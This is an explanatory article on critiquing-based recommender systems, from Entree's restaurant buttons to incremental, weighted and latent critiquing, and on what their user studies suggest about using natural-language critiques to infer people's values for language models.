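# What critiquing-based recommenders teach about natural language critique as a value learning signal

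## What critiquing-based recommenders are and why they bear on value learning

A critiquing-based recommender is a program that helps a person choose an item, such as a flat, a restaurant or a camera, from a large collection. The program suggests an item, the person reacts to it ("like this, but cheaper"), and the program uses the reaction to find a better suggestion. Computer scientists have built such systems since the 1990s and tested many of them on real users. Those tests are now relevant to chatbots, because people correct chatbots' answers in much the same way, and developers treat some of these corrections as evidence of what people want.

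A student's search for housing shows the loop at work. The example comes from Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, which first appeared in 2007. Its catalogue has seven places:

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
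| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

The student starts by asking only for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university but hasn't said so. No option meets all three wishes, so she will have to compromise. The example assumes she would pick the 600-franc studio (option 4) if she saw the whole list.

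The program shows her option 1, the cheapest apartment. She objects that it is furnished, so the program finds the most similar unfurnished one, option 3, which is 14 minutes away. She asks for ten minutes at most and gets option 7, which is similar to option 3 but costs 800 francs. She says that is too expensive, and the program returns to option 3. It keeps no record of her earlier objections, so she can go back and forth between options 3 and 7 indefinitely without ever seeing option 4.

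A program that does keep a record gets her to option 4 with two critiques. It adds "unfurnished" to "low rent" and shows her option 3, then adds the ten-minute limit and shows her option 4. The record is a preference model, the system's representation of what the user wants.

A critique states what a person wants to be different about an item they have been shown, called the reference item. The critique makes little sense without the reference item, because "cheaper" means under 800 francs when option 7 is on the screen and under 600 when option 3 is. One round of suggestion, critique and new suggestion is a critiquing cycle. The student made only unit critiques, each about a single attribute. "Cheaper and closer, even if it's smaller" would be a compound critique with a trade-off, since she would accept a worse value on one attribute to get better values on others. Her critiques were user-initiated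 because she put them together herself. If she had clicked on one of several critiques that the program offered, it would have been system-suggested.

A questionnaire could record a preference she doesn't have, as Viappiani and his co-authors show with the same example. Suppose the first question is whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no view on this, but she may tick "apartment" because she thinks apartments usually come unfurnished, and the best match then shifts from option 4 to option 3 or even option 7. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney calls such an answer a means objective, something people ask for because they believe it goes along with what they actually want. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, add that people are unaware of some preferences until they see them violated. A traveller, for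 example, does not think to name an airport she wants to avoid until she sees an itinerary that has her changing planes there.

### From restaurant buttons to free language

Pu and Chen trace critiquing to 1982, when Williams and Tou proposed it to help novices query a database. It became a type of recommender in the 1990s with the FindMe systems. *The FindMe Approach to Assisted Browsing* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1997) describes these as "tour guides" to large bodies of data. The best known, Entree, recommended restaurants in Chicago and opened to the public on the web in 1996. A visitor could name a favourite restaurant in another city, get the closest Chicago equivalent, then press one of seven critique buttons, including "Less $$", "Nicer", "Quieter" and "More Traditional".

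Burke's *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering* (2000) describes one such visit. The user starts from Chinois on Main in Santa Monica, and Entree recommends Yoshi's Cafe, which also mixes Asian and French cooking. The user presses "Less $$" and gets Lulu's, a creative Asian restaurant in a lower price bracket but without the French influence. The user never asked to lose that influence, but the price button gave them no way to ask to keep it.

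Some early systems had a few compound critiques, such as "sportier" in a car recommender, which meant a bigger engine and faster acceleration and allowed a higher price. The designers had fixed these in advance, and "sportier" is of no use to a buyer who has narrowed the search to family cars. *Dynamic Critiquing* (2004), by Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues at University College Dublin, instead describes a system that generates new compound critiques in every cycle. It compares each remaining item with the one on display, records whether each attribute's value is higher, lower or different, and looks for combinations that recur. If half of the remaining computers have a smaller screen and a larger hard disk than the one on display, "smaller screen, larger disk" can become a button. The critiques available to the user therefore depend on which items remain.

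Pearl Pu, Boi Faltings and their students in Lausanne built systems that left more of the initiative with the user. Users could state a preference about any attribute, in any order, and revise it later, and the program added each critique to an explicit preference model. Their travel planner SmartClient displayed up to 30 itineraries at a time for users to react to.

Chen and Pu (2012), in *Critiquing-based recommenders*, divided the field into three branches: natural language, system-suggested and user-initiated. In the lecture slides *Critiquing-based Recommender Systems and User Experiences*, Chen put FindMe and the Dublin work in the system-suggested branch. The user-initiated branch includes the Lausanne systems and Apt Decision, a rental agent that Shearin and Lieberman (2001), in *Intelligent Profiling by Example*, built to let people react to each feature of an apartment separately.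 The natural language branch includes ExpertClerk, a simulated shop assistant that showed three contrasting garments and took replies such as "this one is too dark for me compared with the other two".

These branches mix two distinctions: who composes the critique, and whether it comes as words or clicks. A typed sentence, for example, is also user-initiated. The second distinction matters for any comparison with language models because most of the evidence comes from clicks. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 121 papers on recommenders that hold a dialogue with the user and found that almost all the critiquing systems used only forms and buttons.

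### Value learning

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want or value from evidence such as their choices, ratings or words, so that an AI system can act accordingly. The student's housing program does this with four attributes and one user. Developers of language models face the same task with far more users and no list of attributes.

In their best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two answers from a language model to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give a probability of 50% and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Finally, the developers train the language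 model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model can now stand in for human judges on answers that nobody has read, but each comparison has taught it only which answer a person preferred. It receives the same data whether the person rejected the other answer for being too long or for being false.

A critique would tell those two judges apart. Developers can use critiques in training, which changes the model itself. For instance, they might collect refinements, which are answers revised in response to critiques, and train the model to answer that way from the start. The change then reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who would have made the opposite critique. People can also use critiques to steer a deployed model, changing its behavior through messages, saved preferences or written rules while its parameters stay the same. Renters already do this. The Philadelphia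 Inquirer (2026) reported in August that those who use AI tools tend to begin with a location and a budget, then refine the search in a back-and-forth with the program, much as the student did but in free language.

A critique carries more information than a rating. In Burke's example, a person who dislikes the film *Die Hard* might find it too violent or not violent enough. A thumbs-down doesn't distinguish between the two, though they call for very different recommendations.

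Burke also tested how much the extra information helps, using logs of about 50,000 Entree sessions. He set aside half of the data for testing and selected the 199 people in it who had rated at least 15 restaurants. He then gave several methods a set of seven restaurants for each person, one the person had apparently liked and six they had moved away from, and had each method pick the liked one. Most of the methods reduced each reaction to a point on a scale from dislike to like. The most successful one used the meaning of the critiques, so if two people left the same restaurant, one for something cheaper and the other for something nicer, it treated them as disagreeing rather than agreeing. Given only four of a person's reactions, it picked the right restaurant more than 95% of the time, compared with one time in seven for random guessing.

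This is good evidence that critiques are informative, at least among heavy users, but much weaker evidence about values. Entree's users were never asked whether they were satisfied, so Burke had to count the restaurant at which a person stopped browsing as a success, and he conceded that some may have given up in frustration. The logs also ended a session after ten minutes of inactivity and did not identify returning visitors, so they can't show whether a person who wanted somewhere quieter on Friday wanted the same on Monday. Burke expected ratings gathered over a longer period to reflect a greater diversity of goals.

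It is still unclear how much of what a critique adds is evidence about stable values. A user may ask for something "cheaper" because of a lifelong dislike of waste, a month when money is short, or surprise at the price of the reference item. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley 2011, first published in 2004) includes a made-up dialogue that shows the difficulty. A man looking for dinner asks for a cheap Indian place in Palo Alto. The program finds none and offers to drop the limit on price. He decides he would like Chinese instead, turns down the first restaurant without giving a reason and accepts the second. The paper's system, the Adaptive Place Advisor, used what it learned about a user in later conversations, so it had to treat some of this as lasting, but it is hard to say which part. The man may not have wanted Chinese food until the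 program found no match, and psychologists have long argued that people construct many preferences while choosing.

### What makes recommenders a useful test, and where the comparison is weak

Recommender studies can test such doubts in a way that is hard to do with a language model. Because the catalogue is finite and fully known, the researcher can show participants every option after they have used the tool and chosen, then see whether they switch. The share who keep their choice is the tool's decision accuracy. Viappiani and colleagues used this check in a supervised study with 40 people. They acknowledge some of its limits, treating it as a measure of the tool and not as a model of how people decide. The check shows whether people keep their choice after seeing the alternatives, but not whether they would still prefer it a year later.

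The samples are small. Where Chen's slides give the number of participants in an experiment, it is between 18 and 72. A good part of the literature had no participants. In the first tests of dynamic critiquing, Reilly and colleagues simulated a user who had a target computer from the start and always picked a critique compatible with it. Such a simulation can show how quickly a method narrows a search, but not whether people's preferences change along the way, because the simulated user's preferences are fixed by design. Questions about human values require trials with real users, like the large one McCarthy and colleagues (2005) ran for *On the Evaluation of Dynamic Critiquing*, which noted that earlier evaluations had relied on artificial users.

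The comparison with language models is weak in two ways. First, products have listed attributes, so when the student says "cheaper", the program can check whether the next suggestion has a lower rent. An answer to a question about grief or tax law has no listed attribute for "less preachy", so a person or a model has to interpret the critique before anyone can act on it. Second, answers don't come from a finite catalogue that a person could read through afterwards to see whether they would switch.

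The other weakness is that the critic may not be the user. The student will live in the place she picks, and she can visit it first. The Inquirer's renters who took suggestions from the chatbot Claude still read reviews and toured buildings before they moved. But when developers collect critiques for training, the critic is often a paid worker who judges an answer on behalf of strangers and may be unable to tell whether a piece of code is safe or a medical claim is true. That worker's critique may be sincere and well phrased and still be poor evidence of what the model's later users would want.

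## How a critique updates a model of what the user wants

The simplest way to act on a critique is to discard every item that fails it. In the design that Reilly and colleagues started from, the program then shows whichever remaining item is most similar to the reference item:

next item = the item with the highest similarity to the reference item, among the items that satisfy the critique

Under this rule, the user doesn't have to say how much cheaper the next option should be, and the designer needs only a measure of similarity. But the rule treats every critique as a strict requirement. Someone who rejects an 800-franc apartment as too expensive will not see one at 805 francs next, even if it is twice the size.

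The designer also has to decide whether to remove items the user has already turned down. McSherry and Aha (2007), in *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing*, point out that either choice can fail. If the program removes those items, a user who looks for something cheaper, finds nothing suitable and wants to go back may find that the only product she would have accepted is gone. If the program keeps them, some products that meet all her requirements may be unreachable by any sequence of critiques, as happened to the student who went back and forth between options 3 and 7 without ever seeing option 4.

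### Keeping a history

Incremental critiquing, which Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Incremental Critiquing*, uses the user's past critiques as the preference model. Salamó, Reilly and colleagues (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery from User Preferences in Conversational Recommendation*, set out the algorithm. The newest critique still works as a filter. The program then ranks the items that pass it by a mixture of two scores:

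compatibility = stored critiques that the item satisfies / all stored critiques

quality = 0.75 × compatibility + 0.25 × similarity to the reference item

An item therefore no longer has to satisfy the older critiques. An item that satisfies nine of ten stored critiques and has a similarity of 0.9 gets a quality score of 0.90. That is higher than the 0.875 for an item that satisfies all ten but has a similarity of 0.5.

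A user's critiques can contradict each other, so the program needs a rule for cleaning up the critique history. Contreras and Salamó illustrate the rule with cameras in *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders*. The program stores each critique as an attribute, a direction and a value, so "cheaper" about a $300 camera becomes "price below $300". If the user later looks at a $400 camera and asks for a more expensive one, no camera can satisfy both critiques, so the program deletes the older one. If the user instead asks for something cheaper than a $200 camera, the new critique makes the old one redundant and replaces it. The program can keep both critiques when they leave a range open, as when a traveler asks for a vacation that costs less than 2,500 and then for one that costs more than 1,000.

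The recency rule treats the later of two conflicting critiques as closer to what the user wants. Contreras and Salamó justify this by saying that users learn about the products as they go. That is plausible, but the program can't distinguish learning from a mistake, so one careless click late in a session deletes an earlier preference that the user may have thought about carefully.

Later versions give recent critiques more weight even when no critiques conflict. Salamó and her co-authors tried giving each item a score that starts at 0.5. Each new critique moves the score a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 if the item satisfies it, or toward 0 if it doesn't. With a fraction of 0.2, an item that fails one critique and satisfies the next ends at 0.52, while an item that does the reverse ends at 0.48. Contreras and Salamó use a steeper variant in which later critiques change the scores by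 larger factors.

### Weights, and preferences the user can take back

None of these rules records how much one attribute matters compared with another. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis, does. In its simplest form, a value function V scores the possible values of each attribute, a weight w expresses the attribute's importance, and the utility of an item is the weighted sum:

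U(item) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

*A Comparative Study of Compound Critique Generation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Pu, 2006) describes a program that adjusts attribute weights automatically. The weights start equal. In each cycle, the program finds the five items with the highest utility and describes each one as a compound critique of the reference item, such as "faster, but more expensive". When the user picks a critique, the item it describes becomes the new reference item. The program then doubles the weight of every attribute on which the new item is at least as good as the old one, and halves the other weights.

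Picking "faster, but more expensive" therefore quadruples the weight of speed relative to price. The factor is the same whether the faster computer costs 10 francs more or 1,000, because Zhang and Pu set it, not the user. The rule also doubles the weight of any attribute that stayed the same, including ones the user never looked at.

In simulations with a fixed target, this program needed 4.7 cycles on average to reach the right computer, compared with 6.4 for the Dublin group's compound critiques and 9.0 for unit critiques alone. The two groups then tested both kinds of compound critique on 83 people choosing among more than 400 laptops. In *A Comparison of Two Compound Critiquing Systems*, Reilly, Zhang and colleagues (2007) found no significant difference in the number of cycles. The systems differed in how they generated critiques as well as in how they updated their models, so the trial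 doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Still, if the weights had captured what people wanted much better than a history of critiques does, sessions using them should have been shorter.

Faltings, Pu and Zhang (2005), in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, wanted a model that the user could revise directly. They represent each preference as a soft constraint, a function that adds or subtracts points from an item's score without ruling the item out. Suppose a car buyer says she likes red, which gives red cars 1 point. She then learns that black is available and prefers it, so black gets 2. The program shows her a green car, which she dislikes, so green gets −1. The totals are the same as if she had scored all three colors in advance, but she can state these preferences in any order and withdraw one without changing the others. If she decides that black bumpers scratch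 too easily, she can limit the bonus for black to cars with chrome bumpers.

The utility of an item is again a weighted sum, this time over whatever constraints the user has stated so far:

U(item) = sum of (weight × points) over all current constraints

Adding up the points lets a strength make up for a weakness. The alternative is to rank items by their worst score, so that no amount of space makes up for a bad location. Faltings and his colleagues found that addition better matched their users' intuitions about trade-offs.

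They illustrate the method with four apartments in and around Lausanne:

| Apartment | Price | Square meters | Location | Minutes to bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 25 | Center | 12 |
| 2 | 600 | 24 | Renens | 15 |
| 3 | 900 | 30 | Morges | 8 |
| 4 | 800 | 35 | Renens | 2 |

The user will pay up to 700, wants at least 30 square meters, and prefers the center to Morges and Morges to Renens. The program scores price as 700 minus the price, with a weight of 1; size as the surface minus 30, with a weight of 20; and location as 2, 1 or 0 points, with a weight of 100. Apartment 1 gets −100 for price, −100 for size and +200 for location, for a total utility of 0. Apartments 2, 3 and 4 have utilities of −20, −100 and 0. Apartments 1 and 4 tie for first place, but in this example the user accepts only an apartment with a utility above zero, so she has to compromise.

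Faltings and his co-authors describe three kinds of trade-off. In a value trade-off, the user changes how much she likes a particular value of an attribute. For instance, she realizes that Morges has the best school for her children and adds a constraint that gives apartments there 200 points. In a utility trade-off, she changes the weight of an existing preference, such as by raising the weight of size from 20 to 30. In an outcome trade-off, she adds a new preference after noticing something in one of the options. For example, she sees that apartment 4 is very close to a bus stop and adds 100 points for any apartment less than three minutes from one.

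| | Apt. 1 | Apt. 2 | Apt. 3 | Apt. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial utility | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0 |
| After the value trade-off (school in Morges) | 0 | −20 | 100 | 0 |
| After the utility trade-off (size matters more) | −50 | −80 | −100 | 50 |
| After the outcome trade-off (close to a bus) | 0 | −20 | −100 | 100 |

The school moves apartment 3 from last to first, while each of the other changes breaks the tie in favor of apartment 4. Any increase in the weight of size or any bonus for the bus puts apartment 4 ahead, but the bonus for Morges has to exceed 100 before apartment 3 becomes acceptable. With a bonus of 80, apartment 3 would still be tied for last. Learning about the school gives the user a reason to prefer Morges, but she still has to decide how many points that reason is worth.

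### Probabilities and learned user vectors

A critique can also count as uncertain evidence. Medlar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, developed a method for settings such as the speed of a video game character. If a player says "too slow" at speed x, the best speed for that player is probably somewhere above x. Suppose that people's ideal speeds follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of each critique is then

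P("too fast" at x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

P("too slow" at x) = 1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the mean ideal speed is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a speed of 60 should draw the response "too fast" from about 84% of players. The researchers try out random speeds on many people and look for the μ and σ that make the recorded critiques most probable. Each critique gives only a direction, but critiques of many different reference items together locate the ideal.

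Medlar and his colleagues checked the method with a jar of 568 jelly beans. They asked each of 60 people at a conference whether the jar held more or fewer beans than a random number between 0 and 1,000, then asked them to estimate the number of beans. The more-or-fewer answers implied 455 beans and the estimates averaged 466. Both were about 100 too low, but they were close to each other, so the more-or-fewer answers had recovered what the group believed, including its error.

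All the models so far need a list of attributes, but recommenders for books or beer often work without one. They learn a vector, or list of numbers, for each user and each item from past behavior. To predict how much a user will like an item, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The entries have no names, so none stands for "bitter". Latent critiquing therefore learns to map words in users' reviews to the space of user vectors.

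Li, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications*, keep a strength c for each aspect that reviewers mention, such as bitterness. It starts at k, the number of times the user has mentioned the aspect in reviews. When the user critiques the aspect, the program lowers the strength and recomputes the user vector:

new c = old c − (k or 1, whichever is larger)

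new user vector = vector learned from past behavior + translation of all the strengths

In another version the program averages the last two terms instead of adding them. One critique then moves a beer drinker who has mentioned bitterness seven times from 7 to 0, and one who has never mentioned it from 0 to −1. The same complaint leaves the longtime fan of bitter beer neutral and makes the other drinker averse to it. Li and his co-authors chose the step size so that a critique would match the strength of the user's earlier opinion, which is an assumption about people.

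Other versions set the step differently. *Positive and Negative Critiquing for VAE-based Recommenders* (2022) describes some that average the user's vector with the critique's, and others that choose the weights by solving an optimization problem. In *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), the program generates keywords to explain each recommendation. When the user critiques a keyword, the program adjusts the underlying vector in small steps until the keywords generated from it are close enough to the corrected list.

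Latent critiquing lets one critique affect many items. When a user turns down a bitter beer, the program also lowers the scores of other beers whose vectors point in a similar direction, including some that no reviewer has called bitter. The program learned these links from other people's behavior, and they may not hold for the user who made the critique.

### What a critique identifies

A critique establishes rather little apart from what each program adds to it. "Cheaper" shows that the person would rather pay less, all else equal. In the additive model, this gives the sign of the weight on price, which the designer could have guessed.

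Accepting a trade-off reveals more. Suppose a renter accepts one square meter less in return for a rent that is 200 francs lower, with all else equal. If w_size is the utility of a square meter and w_price the utility of a franc saved, then

200 × w_price − w_size ≥ 0, so w_size / w_price ≤ 200

A square meter is worth at most 200 francs to her. If she then refuses to give up a square meter for 10 francs, it is worth at least 10. This range is still too wide to determine which apartment she should take. With the original weights for price and location in the Lausanne example, she should take the small apartment in the center if a square meter is worth less than 20 francs to her, and the large one in Renens if it is worth more.

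We also can't tell from her answers how strongly she feels. Doubling all the weights in the example changes the initial utilities to 0, −40, −200 and 0, but the ranking stays the same. A mildly choosy renter and a desperate one can therefore make the same critiques. It is also unclear how widely the exchange rate applies. She may give up her thirty-fifth square meter for 200 francs but refuse to give up her twentieth, and a model that values every square meter equally can't represent the difference. The rate may also hold only for this move.

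A program needs numbers to rank items, so it has to get any that the critique doesn't supply from another source. Faltings and his colleagues let the user set the weights, and they build a new model for each task because they expect preferences to change between sessions. Zhang and Pu use a factor of two. One of Salamó's methods aims for the median of the remaining items. If a user wants to pay less than 2,000 and the remaining vacations cost 1,800, 1,650, 1,600, 1,570, 1,460 and 1,350, the program looks for one near 1,585. These choices are sensible, but they put some of the designer's guesses into the model, so it isn't purely a record of the user's values.

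Some weights don't measure how important an attribute is to the user. In another of Salamó's methods, an attribute's weight falls from 1 to as little as 0.5 as an item satisfies more of the user's critiques of that attribute. The weights apply to the similarity score, and the best remaining items differ mostly on attributes that the user has not yet critiqued. A low weight can therefore belong to an attribute that the user cared enough about to critique, so it shouldn't be read as indifference.

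### A critique as a choice among things to say

If "cheaper" on its own says so little, the fact that the user said "cheaper" and not "bigger" may say more. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this idea precise for robots that learn from people. They treat all kinds of feedback, from comparing two options to switching the robot off, as choices that people make imperfectly but better than chance. To use their method, a designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which maps each option to the behavior it would lead to. If r is the reward the person assigns to an outcome, then

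P(option) = exp(β × r(outcome of that option)) / sum of exp(β × r(outcome)) over all options

The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the best option. At zero they choose at random. As β grows, they almost always choose the best, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that no other option has a higher reward. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the formula for training reward models from comparisons. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

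P(r, given the choice) ∝ P(the choice, given r) × P(r)

Suppose a renter looking at apartment 4 in the Lausanne example can say either "cheaper", which would bring up apartment 2, or "more central", which would bring up apartment 1. The program considers two hypotheses equally likely: that she has the original weights, or that price matters twice as much to her. Under the original weights, apartment 2 has a utility of −20 and apartment 1 has a utility of 0. If price counts double, the utilities are 80 and −100. With β at 0.01, she would say "cheaper" 45% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second. If she says it, the program raises the probability that price counts double from 50% to 66%.

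That result depends on β. If the program sets β to 0.1, the same word raises the probability to 89%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the learner draws overly strong conclusions from people's errors. It recommends estimating β from the data and finds that a model with an estimated β can approximate many known biases.

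The result also depends on what else the renter could have said. If the only button had been "cheaper", she would have pressed it under either hypothesis, and the program would have learned nothing. A program that suggests the critiques has an exact list of the options, but it has to infer them if the renter writes freely. Jeon et al. give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

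This approach is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) applies the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off.

Two studies from 2022 extend it to the question of scope. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, imagine an expert teaching a novice to pick mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction ("take that one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"). What is best to say depends on H, the number of choices the novice will make before getting further advice:

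usefulness = (1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices

Instructions work best when the horizon H is 1 and only the mushrooms in view matter, but descriptions are better when H is 10 and future choices get 90% of the weight. In the simulation, a speaker with a long enough horizon talked about green mushrooms although none were in view, because green was generally the most useful feature to know about.

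Critiques probably have a short horizon, since they start from whatever is on the screen. A renter who wants a good apartment today will mention what is wrong with the one shown, which may not be what matters most to her over the years. A program that treats her complaint as a general description of her preferences will give too much weight to the faults of the items it happened to show. Sumers and his colleagues reduce this risk by having the learner estimate both the speaker's horizon and preferences.

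Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, apply similar reasoning to booking flights. If a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive, a program that looks only at the choice might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered and leaves the price open. Their model therefore treats what people say as a mixture:

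P(utterance) = α × P(utterance as a way to get the right flight now) + (1 − α) × P(utterance as a description of general preferences)

The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of online workers, one playing the customer and the other the booking agent. The customer described the best of three flights, and in later rounds the agent could guess or ask again. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as pointing to a flight. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, so this result comes from pairs who communicated unusually well. Even when customers tried to describe everything they wanted, their trade-offs between features remained ambiguous.

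*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) splits each comment into a sentiment and the features it is about, without modeling the choice of words. For example, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" lowers the value of being in the kitchen. The method can handle almost any phrasing, but it too needs the comment to express a reward function.

### Is there a fixed utility behind the words?

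These models of language and choice all assume that the speaker has a stable reward function, and the experiments built that assumption in. Lin and her colleagues gave each customer a random set of eight weights to act on, and Sumers and his colleagues define their speaker as someone who knows the true rewards. Such studies show that a program can recover preferences people already have and are trying to convey, but not that people looking for an apartment have such preferences.

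Recommenders provide a better test, because their users bring their own wishes and sometimes contradict themselves. In the earlier example, a person asks for a camera under $300 and later for one over $400. In Jeon and her colleagues' basic model, the probability of a series of choices is the product of the individual probabilities, so the order makes no difference, and the model has to treat the contradiction as noise. Incremental critiquing deletes the older critique, so the order determines the outcome. People's final choices could help compare the two approaches. If those choices fit later critiques better than earlier ones, a fixed utility with random errors doesn't fully explain them.

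A user who appears to reverse a preference may not have changed her values. When a renter in Lausanne moves Morges to the top of her list, she appears to have changed her mind about location, but she may have wanted a good school all along, and the model had no attribute for schools. A user's beliefs can also mislead the model. A student might tick "apartment" because she thinks apartments come unfurnished, then choose an unfurnished studio. Her stated housing type would change, even though she wanted an unfurnished place throughout.

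A designer can keep the assumption of a fixed utility in such cases by adding the missing attributes and modeling what the user believes. But each addition gives the program more unknowns to estimate from the same few words. With enough unknowns, some fixed utility will fit almost any sequence of critiques, so evidence can no longer count against the assumption.

Inferring what the user wants is harder when the interaction itself shapes the preference. Pu and Chen note that people's stated preferences can be inconsistent, and Faltings and colleagues cite research suggesting that eliciting preferences changes them. If seeing the button "smaller screen, larger disk" makes a shopper start to care about disks, the reward function depends on the options the program offered. Bayes' rule can still produce an estimate, but that estimate will partly describe the effect of the menu. Jeon and colleagues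 warn more generally that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

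## What critiquing costs the user and how far it improves the choice

A program learns little from a single critique about what someone wants, so it needs several. For each one, the user has to read the suggested item, notice what is wrong with it and find a way to say so. The people who built critiquing-based recommenders wanted to know whether this effort leads to better choices and how much of it users will put up with.

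### Effort and accuracy

Most of the user studies start from the framework in John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson's *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), which argues that people choose among several decision strategies by weighing how good a decision each is likely to produce against how much thought it takes. A thorough strategy is to calculate every option's utility as a weighted sum of its attribute values. A much easier one is elimination by aspects, in which a person sets a cutoff for the most important attribute, discards every option that fails it, and moves on to the next attribute.

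The student looking for housing could quickly discard everything above 500 francs, but she would lose the 600-franc studio that suits her best. The thorough strategy of checking every feature of every option would keep the studio, but for a catalogue of 55 tablet computers with ten features each, it means looking at 550 values.

A program that does the calculations for a user won't necessarily help her choose better. According to earlier research cited in *User Decision Improvement and Trust Building in Product Recommender Systems* (Chen, 2008), people notice at once how much effort a choice takes, but they learn only later, if at all, whether it was a good one. They may therefore use a decision aid to save effort and choose no better than they would have without it. A researcher who measures only how quickly people finish would count that as a success.

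In her thesis, written under Pearl Pu in Lausanne, Chen measures both the effort of critiquing and its benefit to the user. For effort, she counts critiquing cycles and minutes, and asks users to rate how hard the search felt. To measure decision accuracy, she lets users sort and compare the whole catalogue after they have chosen, and encourages them to switch if they see anything they like better. She also asks how confident they are in their choice. Pu, Faltings and colleagues (2010), in *Usability Guidelines for Product Recommenders Based on Example Critiquing Research*, later used accuracy, confidence and effort to work out which of the three a recommender should favor at each point.

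Keeping a choice doesn't prove that it was right. People may feel committed to a decision they have just spent four minutes on and announced. They may also be tired, and the effort-accuracy framework predicts that some will skimp on the work of reviewing 55 products. Both effects would make a poor tool look accurate.

Other errors make choices look worse than they were. If a user switches from her second-favorite camera to her favorite, her first choice counts as a complete failure, even if she barely prefers the new one. The same happens if she switches because the catalogue changed what she wanted, although her first choice may have suited her when she made it. Having some participants review the catalogue a week later would help show whether people keep a choice because it is right or because they feel committed to it, but their preferences could also change during that week.

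### What different kinds of feedback ask of the user

Rana, Sanner and colleagues (2023), in *User Experience and The Role of Personalization in Critiquing-Based Conversational Recommendation*, list four forms of feedback a program can ask for: giving a value for an attribute, rating a suggestion, picking one suggestion out of several, and critiquing. The forms differ in how much effort they take and how ambiguous the answer is.

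If the student looking at the 800-franc apartment gives a value, such as "at most 600 francs", the program has an exact rent limit to search with. But she has to come up with the number, and if she sets it too low, she rules out places she would have taken. Giving the apartment two stars out of five is easier, but the rating doesn't show what was wrong with it. Picking the 600-franc studio from a list takes one click, but she has to read the list first, and her choice doesn't show whether she picked it for the rent or for the shorter walk. Asking for something "cheaper" identifies the attribute and the direction without requiring a number.

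Rana and colleagues describe critiques as relatively unambiguous and say they require little effort from the user. They also say that people with minimal understanding of the attributes might still be able to use critiques. That seems right for a critique such as "cheaper", but less plausible for one that trades processor speed against battery life, which requires some idea of how much speed one needs.

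A program can use more than one form of feedback. In *Adaptive Selection*, McGinty and Smyth (2006) combined critiques with picking a preferred item, and chose suggestions for their variety instead of their similarity. They report dramatic improvements in several experiments. Variety probably helps because a user's pick among three nearly identical laptops gives the program almost no information about their preferences.

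Critiquing also takes more effort when attributes depend on each other. In *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, Chen and Pu (2010) describe a shopper who presses "cheaper" cycle after cycle until the price is acceptable, and only then notices that the processor is too slow. She has to undo the price critiques, having gained little from them. A compound critique such as "cheaper, but with a slower processor" would have shown her this tradeoff at the start.

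Chen and Pu cite a live trial of dynamic critiquing in which sessions averaged 29 cycles with unit critiques and 6 when users actively picked the compound critiques. If users decided how often to pick compound critiques, some of this reduction may come from differences between the users. People with a clear idea of what they want might both recognize a useful compound critique and finish sooner.

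### Seven suggestions or one

Chen describes an earlier trial in which Pu and a colleague compared critiquing with a sortable list, the tool most shops offer. They gave 22 people both tools and asked them to find products that met certain trade-offs. The tools did about equally well on simple trade-offs, but on complex ones, people who used critiques were 15% faster and made 75% fewer errors. Because the experimenters set the trade-offs, the trial shows that critiquing helps people carry out a search that is already defined, but not that they end up with something they like better.

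Chen then compared two kinds of critiquing. In example critiquing, the Lausanne group's system, the user sees seven products, picks one as the reference item and fills in a form that says what to improve and what she would give up. She then gets seven more. Dynamic critiquing, the Dublin method, shows one product at a time, with three suggested compound critiques and a set of buttons for unit critiques. Each click brings up one new product.

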